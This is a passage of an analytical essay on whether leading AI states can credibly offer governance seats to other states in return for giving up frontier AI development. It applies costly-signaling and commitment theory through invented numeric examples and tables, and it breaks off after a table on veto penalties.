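# Costly signaling and the credibility of governance seats offered by leading AI states

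## The bargain: a say in AI decisions in return for giving up frontier development

A few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, train the world's most capable AI systems. Researchers have proposed that the governments of these two countries ask other states to stay out of frontier AI development and offer them something in return. The offer might include money, use of the systems, military protection, or a governance seat, meaning a formal place in a body that discusses, advises on or decides how companies and governments develop and use AI. A state that accepts a seat in return for giving up its own program does so now and relies on the leading state to listen to it later.

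The decisions at stake concern training and deployment. Frontier training is the computation that produces an AI system at least as capable as any built so far. A company does this by running a data center full of specialized chips for weeks or months. Deployment means putting a trained system to use. This includes use within the company, such as writing code for its own engineers.

### Who leads, and what the others would give up

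*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "frontier AI states" for countries that host the most advanced developers. In January 2025 these were mainly the United States and China, though companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates might later add their countries to the group. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China could therefore be on either side of the bargain, offering seats to weaker states or being asked by the United States to stop frontier development.

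Treaty proposals usually use the amount of computation in a training run to define what a state would give up. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

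*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, so a signatory would give up the right to do a training run that one company has already done. It would also have to keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility, and stop some kinds of AI research altogether. The United States and China would accept the same limits and be the first members of the agreement's governing Executive Council, which might later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI.

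Other versions of the bargain require less. Under O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), members would regulate their own frontier developers and help keep dangerous capabilities away from non-members. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a project of the United States and its allies could carry out the frontier training, and states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

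How much a recipient would give up is open to dispute. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that middle powers are exceedingly unlikely to build frontier systems anyway. If so, they would be giving up something they never had, and a modest seat might be a fair return. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues instead that mid-sized economies could challenge the two leaders if they combined their resources. Otherwise, they can adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent on them, or hold back and fall behind economically and militarily.

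Leicht is probably right about a small state acting alone. But a ban would also rule out the joint route, and China would give up a great deal under any version. Some states also have other things to offer. O'Keefe points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for advanced AI chips, so Dutch cooperation on export controls is valuable regardless of any Dutch frontier model.

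### Why a leader would ask

A leading state that fears catastrophe gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both halted, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A leader might also want others to hold back while it continues. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) suggests that a secure American lead would allow an American project to slow down, test its systems and do more safety work without a rival close behind. Amodei (2026), the head of the American developer Anthropic, makes a related case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention can keep up. He adds that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies,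 according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

But a leader that cared only about staying ahead would make the same request. The Chinese newspaper Global Times read Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that the Soviet Union likewise rejected the Baruch Plan, the early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a bid to preserve American dominance.

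Economists call this kind of hidden intention a type. For example, two people may submit identical loan applications, one intending to repay and the other to disappear, and the bank cannot tell from the applications which is which. Here, the sincere type of leader intends to respect the voice it offers, while the opportunist intends to override it when convenient.

So far the full bargain is mostly a proposal. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty is missing, and Alberto reports that President Trump turned down Amodei's slowdown. That refusal does not rule out the bargain, because a leading state that will not slow down may still want everyone else to.

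### What a leader could offer

Justen sorts the possible payments into four clusters, and warns that some items fit none of them neatly:

- Money and resources, such as aid, energy, infrastructure, disaster insurance or access to AI-driven investment funds.
- Access to AI: monitored use of leading models, models one to three generations old, or computing power that can run existing systems but not train new ones.
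- National security benefits, from help with cyber defense to protection in a war, in extreme cases under the American nuclear umbrella.
- "Seats at the table", which range from regular briefings to some sort of decision rights over frontier AI.

Seats are a minor part of most other lists of inducements. Dennis and colleagues divide benefits into development resources, access to systems and financial proceeds, and treat the representation of poorer countries in AI governance as a separate recommendation. Scholefield and colleagues found three inducements in the treaty literature (joint research, shared resources and trade) and thought the last two the most promising. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and economic benefits and defend one another. Each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the smaller members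 would get no formal say over what the United States builds. O'Keefe goes further than most. He wants recipients "in the driver's seat" in defining the benefits, and foresees procedures to check stronger members' unilateral impulses. But he thinks an international body able to regulate national AI industries directly is out of reach for now, because states guard their sovereignty over them.

Some forms of compensation are easier for the leader to take back than others. Justen notes that a government can usually keep cash it has received, whereas an American provider could switch off remote access to a model at any time, so a promise of access requires more trust. O'Keefe worries that a recipient given chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) could break the agreement and keep them. Measures that protect the leader if the recipient breaks the agreement tend to leave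 the recipient more exposed if the leader does. A seat is unusual because the leader can take away its value without withdrawing it, by no longer considering the recipient's views.

Recipients have reasons to take the risk of a broken promise seriously. Dennis and colleagues note that a state that has planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the leader reneged. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that international benefit-sharing has rarely reduced imbalances of power. Their main example is global health, where poorer countries have given access to their genetic resources but usually have not received the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticizes a plan over who writes its terms. The plan mentions developing countries once, as recipients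 of benefits the coalition might choose to distribute.

### When a seat shares power

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which passes on gains from AI without much altering the balance of power between provider and recipient, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient enough to change that balance. His examples of power-sharing are transferring frontier model weights, transferring offensive military technology, and granting veto authority over key decisions on development and deployment. The distinction is fuzzy, as he acknowledges, because a large enough payment that the leader can never reclaim also starts to look like power-sharing.

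Seats fall on both sides of this line, depending on how much voice they give their holders. Voice is any recognized means of influencing another actor's decision, from a right to comment on it to a right to stop it. A tenants' association has voice if the landlord must hear it before raising the rent. A veto is the power of one party, or a stated minority, to stop a decision that the others want. If two people jointly own a house and a sale needs both signatures, either can block it.

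Justen's list of seats covers much of this range. The United States could invite foreign scientists to join its safety research, let other governments add to the tests that American models must go through, or convene a conference before a major decision. It could also give other states some decision rights over whether and when to use a system, while keeping primary control. He treats a seat as power-sharing to the extent that it carries significant decision-making power. For example, a council of ten states that received the test results for every new American model would give its members information and perhaps some prestige. If the developer also needed the council's consent before deploying a model, the members would hold power over the United States.

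Justen argues that a leader might go that far because a smaller offer may not be enough to secure a large sacrifice from another state. Suppose the United States considered it vital that China stop its most advanced AI work. China might fear that the United States would take the concession, break the agreement and keep sole control of the technology, leaving China with little in return. More aid or better model access would not remove this fear, because the United States could break those promises too. In a tense period, China might even see an attack on American data centers as the safer course.

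The distinction concerns relative power, though, not control over the leader. A state that receives a copy of a model's weights becomes stronger and can keep using the model if relations worsen, but it has no say in the next training run. A veto over that run would give it a say only for as long as the leader respects the veto. Justen sees credibility as a problem for both power-sharing and benefit-sharing.

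Timing makes the problem worse because the recipient gives up frontier development early, while the leader must keep much of its side of the bargain later, when AI may have made it far stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a race to superintelligence. Before anyone knows who will win, a competitor should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, because the expected share is the same but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Both sides therefore have a reason to agree in advance to share, but the winner no longer has that reason once the race is over. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for states signing up to a superpower's project and hoping the superpower will respect their sovereignty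 afterwards.

### The argument against cheap seats

These pieces combine into an argument that recipients should think little of most seats:

1. Recipient states cannot observe the leader's intentions.
2. A leader would offer a seat that costs it little whatever those intentions were.
3. The offer of such a seat therefore tells recipients nothing about the leader's type.
4. Recipients therefore discount the seat, and will give up little or nothing in exchange for it.
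5. Only voice that constrains the leader escapes the discount.

Premises 1 to 3 come from signaling theory, and the section on costly signals tests them by working through the underlying model. Premise 2 also depends on what a leader actually gives up by granting seats, which the section on informing and advisory seats examines using the offers of 2026. Premise 4 is a prediction about how governments behave, so it needs evidence from cases and experiments, which is in a separate section. Premise 5 is the largest claim. The sections on commitments, voting rules, nuclear precedents and the design of a veto cover what would constrain a leading state. The section after those covers whether such a state would ever agree to be constrained, since the premise is of little use to recipients if no leader would.

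The step from 3 to 4 is less secure than it looks, because an offer can be worth having even if it is no evidence of the leader's sincerity. Suppose a seat gives a small country's health ministry two weeks' warning before the release of a model that could help someone engineer a pathogen. The leader gives up almost nothing by providing the warning, and an opportunist might provide it as readily as a sincere leader would. The ministry should still want it, because it can use the two weeks whatever the leader's motives are.

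The expense of an offer also does not show how much it constrains the leader. A leader could spend a billion dollars on a headquarters for the new council in the recipient's capital. The spending might indicate how seriously the leader takes the project, but it would not stop any training runs. A veto could require no sacrifice from the leader at signing but a large one the first time somebody used it.

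## Costly signals: why a cheap concession reveals nothing

Signaling theory, the source of the argument's first three premises, began as an account of hiring. An employer usually cannot tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an employer can learn about applicants' productivity from their education, even if that education is no use in the job. His answer depends on which applicants find education more burdensome. The same reasoning applies to a state that cannot tell whether a leading AI state intends to respect the governance seat it offers.

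### How education can reveal ability

In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 for the employer and another produces 2. Anyone can get an education, but the same amount costs the less productive workers twice as much in money, time and effort. An education of y units costs them y and costs the more productive workers y/2.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education costs a less productive worker 1.5, leaving 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 without it. It costs a productive worker only 0.75, leaving 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the productive workers study, so the employer is right to pay graduates more, even though they learned nothing of value. The result is the same for any threshold between 1 and 2. Everybody studies if the threshold is below 1, and nobody does if it is above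 2.

In a separating equilibrium, each type acts differently, so an observer can tell the types apart, and nobody could do better by changing course alone. In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same signal, so the observer learns nothing from it (Sobel 2007, *Signaling Games*).

People can spend a lot on a signal and still end up pooling. Suppose education costs both groups the same, half the workers belong to each group, and the employer pays graduates 1.5 (the average) and everyone else 1. If the degree costs 0.4, everyone gets one, because the raise of 0.5 more than covers it. The employer then learns nothing from the degree. Spence concludes that a job requirement can persist for years without conveying any information. A signal can distinguish good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less.

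### Four offers to the same recipient

The same method works for governance seats. The numbers here are invented, but they make it possible to compare offers.

A leading state asks a recipient to stop its frontier program. If the recipient stops, it loses 5 and the leader gains 10, whether or not the leader is sincere. A voice in governance is worth 9 to the recipient if the leader heeds it and 0 if the leader ignores it. The recipient puts the probability that the leader is sincere at 0.4. The offer reduces the leader's payoff only if the recipient accepts.

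Suppose the leader offers an advisory seat, and staff and meetings cost 1 for either type of leader. Both types would spend 1 to gain 10, so both make the offer. The recipient therefore still thinks the leader is sincere with probability 0.4. It expects 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 from the seat, which is less than the 5 it would lose, so it refuses.

The leader could try to look more serious by adding an expense of 8 that benefits nobody, such as a headquarters that will stand empty, which raises the total cost of the offer to 9. But if the recipient took this as proof of sincerity, an opportunist would also spend 9 to gain 10, and the proof would be as worthless as a degree that everybody buys. The recipient's belief therefore stays at 0.4, and it refuses again.

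Now suppose the leader offers a veto over some training runs, with penalties for overriding a veto. A sincere leader expects to lose 4 from delayed or dropped runs, for a net gain of 6. An opportunist plans to go ahead with runs that others oppose, so it would lose 14 once the penalties are applied. That would leave it 4 worse off, so it does not make the offer. The recipient of such an offer can therefore be sure that the leader is sincere. The voice is worth the full 9, which is more than 5, so the recipient accepts.

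A very suspicious recipient might treat even the veto as a trick. Game theorists usually rule this out with what Sobel calls the intuitive criterion, under which an observer who sees an unexpected signal should assign no probability to types of sender that could never gain by sending it. An opportunist could not gain by offering this veto even if the recipient believed everything the opportunist said.

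Finally, the leader could pay the recipient 8 before the recipient stops its program. Either type would pay 8 to gain 10, so the recipient learns nothing about the leader's intentions. It accepts anyway, because 8 is more than 5 and it already has the money.

| Offer | Cost to a sincere leader | Cost to an opportunist | Recipient's belief that the leader is sincere | Value to the recipient | Response |
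|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory seat | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | Refuses |
| Advisory seat and a wasted expense of 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | Refuses |
| Veto with penalties | 4 | 14 | 1 | 9 | Accepts |
| Payment of 8 in advance | 8 | 8 | 0.4 | 8 | Accepts |

The empty headquarters and the payment each cost the leader 8 and reveal equally little about it. The recipient responds differently because only the payment makes it better off. A recipient whose loss was 11 would want more than any leader in this example would pay. Penalties heavy enough to make even an opportunist heed the veto would also remove the need to know the leader's type, and the section on commitments covers them.

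### The separating condition

For an offer to reveal a sincere leader, it must cost that leader less than it gains from the recipient's agreement, and cost an opportunist more than it gains. With the same gain for both types, this means:

cost to the sincere leader < gain < cost to the opportunist

For the veto, 4 < 10 < 14. Changing any of these numbers enough would break the result:

- If weaker penalties reduced the opportunist's cost to 9, it would offer the veto too. The recipient's belief would return to 0.4, and if it expected an opportunist to ignore the veto, it would refuse.
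- If recipients used the veto so often that it cost a sincere leader 11, neither type would offer it.
- If the recipient's restraint were worth 20 to the leader instead of 10, an opportunist would accept the loss of 14 as a price worth paying.

The last case is a serious problem for AI agreements, because the penalties must grow with the value of what the recipient gives up. A penalty that would deter a leader from cheating on an ordinary trade deal might be too small to deter it when cheating would remove a rival in frontier AI.

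A leader may also have no suitable offer to make. Spence imagines that workers can get education only in blocks of one unit or three. Three units are more than the productive workers find worthwhile, and one unit does not set them apart. Similarly, a leader might be able to offer only an advisory seat, which an opportunist would also offer, or a veto over everything, which even a sincere leader would refuse to grant.

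Even an offer that meets the condition may not be worth accepting. A leader might prove its sincerity by granting a veto over some minor use of AI, but a recipient that valued the veto at only 3 would still refuse to give up something it valued at 5 in exchange.

The simple argument against low-cost seats therefore needs correcting. It measures the leader's commitment by what the offer costs, but a leader can bear a cost of 9 without revealing whether it is sincere. An offer can also be credible when it costs a sincere leader little. Suppose breaking a promise would cost the leader 12, while keeping it would cost nothing. A sincere leader would lose nothing by making that promise, but an opportunist would lose more than it gained. The third premise still holds in a narrower form: the recipient learns nothing from a seat that both types would find worth offering.

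The assumption that both types gain 10 is questionable. Sobel notes that "burning money", a loss of the same size for every sender, can be informative. The types must then differ in some other way, such as how much they gain from being believed. Suppose a recipient ignored by an opportunist would soon restart its program, so that the opportunist gained only 6. The empty headquarters would then distinguish the types, because spending 9 would be worthwhile for a sincere leader, who would still gain 10, but not for an opportunist.

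But an opportunist could also gain more than a sincere leader. If it hoped to dominate its former rivals, it might gain 15, and it would then match any costly signal that a sincere leader was willing to send. This seems more likely in frontier AI, because a recipient that has dismantled its program may be unable to catch up by the time it discovers the deception.

### Why a trusted leader may not bother

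A recipient that already trusts the leader enough does not need a signal. In the example, it would accept the advisory seat alone if it thought the probability that the leader was sincere was above 5/9, or about 0.56. A close ally that put the probability at 0.7 would expect the seat to be worth 6.3 and would give up its program in return, even though the offer had not changed that estimate.

A leader can also make up for a lack of trust with a little money. The advisory seat is worth 3.6 to the original recipient, so adding a payment of 1.5 would bring the total to 5.1, just enough for it to accept. The seat and payment together cost the leader 2.5. A sincere leader would prefer this to the veto, which costs it 4.

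The recipient has reason to prefer the veto, because if it accepts the seat and the payment, there is a 60 percent chance that it has traded something worth 5 for 1.5 and a voice nobody listens to. With the veto, an opportunist makes no acceptable offer and the recipient keeps its program. Sobel makes the related, more general point that when bad types are rare, everyone sending the same signal with little sacrifice may be more plausible than good types sacrificing a lot to stand out. A leader therefore has the least reason to offer a veto to the states that trust it most.

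### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied signaling to states that want others to believe their threats and commitments. A government can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whether or not it later fights. Or it can tie its hands, for example by publicly making a promise its citizens will punish it for breaking.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because they then have more to lose by backing down. Sunk costs can work for threats because a state that cares more about the disputed territory will spend more to keep it. They work less well for the promise of a seat if a leader who would break the promise wants the recipient's restraint as much as one who would keep it.

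Actual signals are often harder to read. Fearon found it puzzling that the logic against bluffing does not hold in every real case. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) observes that mobilizing troops both costs money and improves a state's chances of winning, and shows that bluffing is possible once a model includes both effects. A leader that built a huge data center for a joint project with its recipients would create the same ambiguity, because it would have spent a great deal but would also have more computing power on its own territory if the project collapsed.

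Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that sunk costs and tied hands are only half of the possibilities. A state can pay a cost when it sends the signal or later, and the cost can either depend on whether it keeps its word or not. Combining these gives four kinds, shown here with examples from AI governance:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | Example |
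|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the outset | No | Building a secure meeting site for an AI council, with no other use |
| Installment | Later | No | Funding the council's inspectors every year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the leader pays only if it breaks the promise | Losing access to foreign chipmaking equipment if it deploys a model over the council's veto |
| Reducible | At the outset | Yes, the leader recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Placing money with a neutral bank, which returns it after ten years of compliance |

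One action can involve several of these. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. Building it is a sunk cost, while guarding it and maintaining the weapons are installment costs. He puts the special facilities for storing nuclear weapons at existing airbases at $384 million in total, and estimates that keeping one such base in Europe costs about $260 million a year. An ally that counted only construction would greatly underestimate what the United States was spending.

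Quek distinguishes installment costs that the sender cannot escape from those it might stop paying. Suppose a leader promises to spend 1 a year on inspectors for eight years. A sincere leader pays 8, but an opportunist can cancel the program after the first year and pay only 1. Because the promise costs the opportunist less, it isn't credible unless another arrangement punishes the leader for canceling. This is why Quek says that some installment costs need tied hands to support them.

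A reducible cost lowers the sender's cost of following through. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed their bags. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantanamo base. The evacuation did little to improve his chances of winning a war, but it reduced what he stood to lose in one.

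For a governance seat, the bank deposit would work in a similar way. Suppose the leader deposits 12. If it respects the council's decisions, it gets the money back, so a sincere leader loses only the use of the money in the meantime. An opportunist loses 12 to gain 10. Nobody has to impose a penalty later, because the leader has already handed over the money. But the recipient has to trust the bank, and both sides must agree on what counts as a breach.

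In the worked example, the useful costs are those that depend on the leader's later conduct. A sincere leader mostly avoids them by keeping its promise, although it may still incur them if an emergency makes it override the council. Sunk costs and inescapable installments fall on sincere and insincere leaders alike. Quek also ran experiments on how people respond to the four kinds of costs, which the section on evidence describes.

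### Signals that governments have considered for AI

In a 2023 brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the same four kinds of cost to AI policy. Their examples of tying hands include national policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models. For sunk costs, they suggest licensing and registration requirements, or large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs include tools that track the use of AI chips in data centers and continuing verification of AI systems. Reducible costs include investments in models that people can more easily interpret.

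These are plausible signals, but a recipient should ask what they signal. Spence points out that education might distinguish good applicants for one job but not for another, because people who find studying easy may have the ability needed for the first job and lack the one needed for the second. Similarly, a licensing law might show that the American government takes dangerous AI seriously, but it would be little evidence that a seat was worth having, because a government that intended to ignore foreign objections could pass it about as easily as one that intended to heed them.

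Accounting for chips comes closer to the separating condition than the other examples, provided the recipient can see the records and the leader cannot easily switch the system off. A leader planning a secret training run would have a strong reason to avoid permanent records of what its chips were doing, while a leader with no such plan would lose mainly money and some confidentiality.

The CSET brief defines a costly signal as a statement or action that harms the sender if it backs down or fails to keep its word. This definition fits tied hands well, but a sender bears a sunk cost even if it keeps its word. The difference matters for governance seats because an opportunist can accept a sunk cost and still break its word later.

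The brief also examines signals about military AI, "democratic AI" (building human rights and privacy into AI systems) and companies' releases of large language models. It warns that signals can be costly by accident. The United States, for example, risks alienating partners that do not share its values, and being accused of hypocrisy, when it promotes democratic AI. Private companies complicate signaling further because they lead much of the innovation and their interests may differ from those of their home governments. A recipient that reads the American government's intentions correctly could still misjudge what an American company will train.

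### When talk is informative without a cost

The main objection to this argument is that people often learn from statements that require no sacrifice. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that they can be credible when the speaker has no reason to lie. In their example, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and does not know whether an applicant named Sally has high or low ability. If the easy job would bore her when her ability is high and the demanding job would stress her when it is low, she can simply tell the company her ability, without needing an expensive degree to prove it.

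The result changes if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability even if she lacked it, so the company should ignore the claim. The bargain over seats resembles this version, since both a sincere leader and an opportunist want the recipient to stop its program.

In *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) prove that when a decision has two options, cheap talk can be informative only if both sides prefer one option in some situation and the other option in another. Here the recipient chooses whether to stop or continue. It would like to continue if the leader is an opportunist, but no leader in the example ever wants it to continue, so a bare promise to respect the seat cannot help the recipient decide.

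Costless signals work better when different types of sender want different responses. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) found, in millions of online bargaining interactions, that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. A seller in a hurry may accept that trade-off, but a patient one would rather wait for a higher price. An opportunistic state offering a governance seat makes no such sacrifice by copying a sincere leader's words.

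A seat can still give the recipient useful information about matters other than the leader's sincerity. For instance, the recipient can believe an early warning that a model could help someone make a pathogen, because both governments want the recipient's hospitals prepared if the danger is real and neither wants a panic if it is not.

Often the two sides' interests will overlap only in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who wants a somewhat different response from the one the receiver would choose. In its model, the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and communication improves as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

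Suppose the leader knows how dangerous a new AI capability is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The recipient wants to restrict its own AI industry by an amount equal to the danger, but the leader wants the restriction to be 0.1 higher because the leader gains from having fewer competitors. If the recipient took precise reports at face value, the leader would exaggerate the danger by 0.1. If the recipient then subtracted 0.1, the leader would exaggerate by 0.2, and so on.

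Two vague messages avoid this. The leader calls the danger "minor" below 0.3 and "serious" above it, and the recipient responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the leader would like a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers the milder response at lower levels and the stronger one at higher levels, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong word.

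If the leader wanted the recipient to go at least 0.25 further, even these two messages would be uninformative, because the leader would call every danger serious. A recipient should therefore be most skeptical of warnings from a leader that stands to gain when others hold back, as does any state that asks others to stop frontier development while it continues its own.

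## Commitments: limiting what the leader can do later

A recipient can be right that a leader is sincere and still end up with a worthless seat, because someone else may be governing by the time a decision matters, and the leader's sincerity doesn't bind a successor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an American example. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, but President Trump later rescinded it.

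The recipient is therefore unsure what the leader intends and knows that those intentions may change. A costly signal can inform it about the leader's present intentions, but it needs a commitment to protect itself if they change. A commitment is an arrangement that changes what the leader can do or will want to do later.

Sunk costs can serve as a signal, but they cannot commit a leader to keeping its promise. Slantchev explains that a state has already incurred them by the time it makes its final choice between war and peace, so they cannot affect that choice. Similarly, a leader deciding whether to override an AI council could not recover the price of the council's headquarters by obeying it. Tied hands can commit a leader because they impose a penalty that it can still avoid by keeping its promise. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits this idea to the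 economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s considered how the United States could credibly threaten to go to war over its interests around the world.

### Institutions as weak commitments

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, calls most international institutions weak commitments because they can punish a member that breaks its word, but not heavily enough to deter every member. She cites Leeds's finding that members of military alliances renege in wartime about 25 percent of the time.

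In her model, one state decides whether to join an institution and a second state decides whether to cooperate with it. The first state then keeps its word or reneges. For governance seats, the leader would be the state that joins, and the recipient would cooperate by stopping its frontier program.

Suppose reneging is worth 10 to either state, but the institution imposes a punishment of 6, which leaves 4. Honest cooperation is worth 7 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one. The reliable state keeps its word because 7 is more than 4, and the unreliable state reneges because 4 is more than 2. Both would renege without the punishment, and neither would if it were more than 8.

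Either type gives up nothing by joining, so both join, and the second state has to decide whether to cooperate without knowing which type it faces. It should cooperate only if the probability that the first state is reliable is above d/(b + d), where b is the second state's gain from honest cooperation and d is its loss from betrayal. In the seat example, b is 4 and d is 5, so the threshold is 5/9, as before.

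An entry cost can remove the gamble. If joining costs 5, a reliable state still gains 2, but an unreliable one would lose 1 and stays out. At a cost of 3 both types might join, and at 8 neither would. The entry cost is a sunk cost, and it would not distinguish the types if both gained equally from joining. It does so here because the punishment has already made cheating worth less to an unreliable state than honest cooperation is worth to a reliable one. A weak penalty and an entry cost can therefore separate the types when neither would be enough alone.

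Martin finds support for this in the history of trade agreements. Mexico negotiated terms for joining the GATT, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, in 1979 but did not implement them. When it tried again in 1985, existing members demanded far more. But an institution's members may mostly comply because it admitted states that would have complied anyway. Martin describes a study by von Stein of an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions. The study found that the rule screened out states that would have struggled to comply and did little to constrain those that signed.

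The same arrangement could fail for frontier AI, where reneging may be worth much more. If reneging were worth 40 and the punishment stayed at 6, a state that reneged would net 34. Even Martin's reliable type, which gets 7 from cooperation, would then renege, and no entry cost could help.

### Why it is harder to reassure than to threaten

The classic work on tied hands mostly concerned threats, but a leader offering a seat is trying to reassure. Yoder argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that reassurance is systematically harder, partly because a rising state will be freer to stop cooperating later and may be behaving well only to avoid opposition while it is weak. Rivals have more reason to believe its threats to fight over territory, since it will probably be more willing to fight as it grows stronger. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro similarly argue in *Coercion and the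 Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so, which is why powerful states need a reputation for restraint.

States also have fewer easy ways to tie their hands when they want to reassure than when they want to threaten. Voters may think a president who backs down from a threat is weak, but one who breaks a promise to foreigners may look tough to them. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, although a survey experiment by Takei found that the risk of reputational damage can make assurances credible. Allies might punish the leading state for breaking its word, but only if they can leave it without too much harm to themselves. Yoder also quotes Fearon as saying that tying hands works less well over long periods because leaders and circumstances change.

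It can also be hard to tell what good behavior is evidence of. In Yoder's example, China's conduct in the South China Sea might reflect an interest in resources, national identity, military power or control of trade, and only some of these would threaten vital American interests. Likewise, a leading AI state could follow a council's advice on medical AI for years without showing that it would accept a delay to frontier training. A recipient that cares most about training should give that record little weight.

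Yoder thinks reassurance is still possible. One remedy he discusses is for a declining power to contain a rising one to a limited degree however the rising state behaves, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. A recipient is usually weaker than the leader from the start, but it could hedge in a similar way by keeping some of its researchers and computing capacity whatever the leader promises. This would also help preserve the leader's reason to reassure it, since Yoder finds that a state reassures only those that could otherwise protect themselves at its expense. The leader has no such reason to reassure a state that could neither build frontier AI nor withhold anything the leader needs.

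### When the leader expects to become dominant

The most detailed application of these ideas to AI is *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could reassure states that fear it will use AI to threaten their survival and might start a war to prevent this. The paper is not about governance seats. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give any country such overwhelming power, but they think the fear of it could itself be dangerous.

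The model has three stages. First, the United States, which alone knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, chooses how costly a signal to send. The adversary then attacks or waits. If the adversary waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit that advantage.

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 40 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained type would give up as much as 20 to send a signal that prevented war. The aggressive type would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 40. The aggressive type would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained type would, so the adversary learns nothing from it.

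Installment costs fail for the same reason if the United States must pay them no matter what it does. An aggressive state could fund foreign inspectors for years while it waited to gain its advantage.

This result does not depend on a threat of war. It also applies to seats when an opportunist gains more than a sincere leader from the recipient's trust, the case raised in the previous section.

### How large a penalty has to be

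Tied hands work differently in the model because the United States incurs a penalty only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive type gains 40 by exploiting it, so a penalty of 30 would still leave it 10 better off. To deter it, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise.

With a large enough penalty, both types promise restraint and keep the promise. The adversary still cannot tell which type it is dealing with, but it can rely on the promise from either one.

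The same thing can happen with a veto. In the original example, an opportunist never offered a veto because it would always override it and lose 14. A more calculating opportunist could offer the veto and respect it, losing 4 to delays, as a sincere leader would, and keeping 6 of its gain of 10. The recipient could then not infer the leader's type from the offer, but would accept it because the veto would still be worth 9.

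Now suppose that advances in AI make breaking the promise more valuable. An opportunist that secured the recipient's restraint and then ignored the veto would gain 40 instead of 10, while respecting the veto would still leave it with 6. The last column of the table still assumes that the recipient thinks the leader is sincere with probability 0.4.

| Opportunist's gain if it ignores the veto | Cost of overriding | Net result of overriding | Net result of respecting the veto | What the opportunist does | Value to the recipient |
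|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | −4 | 6 | Respects it | 9 |
| 40 | 14 | 26 | 6 | Overrides it | 3.6 |
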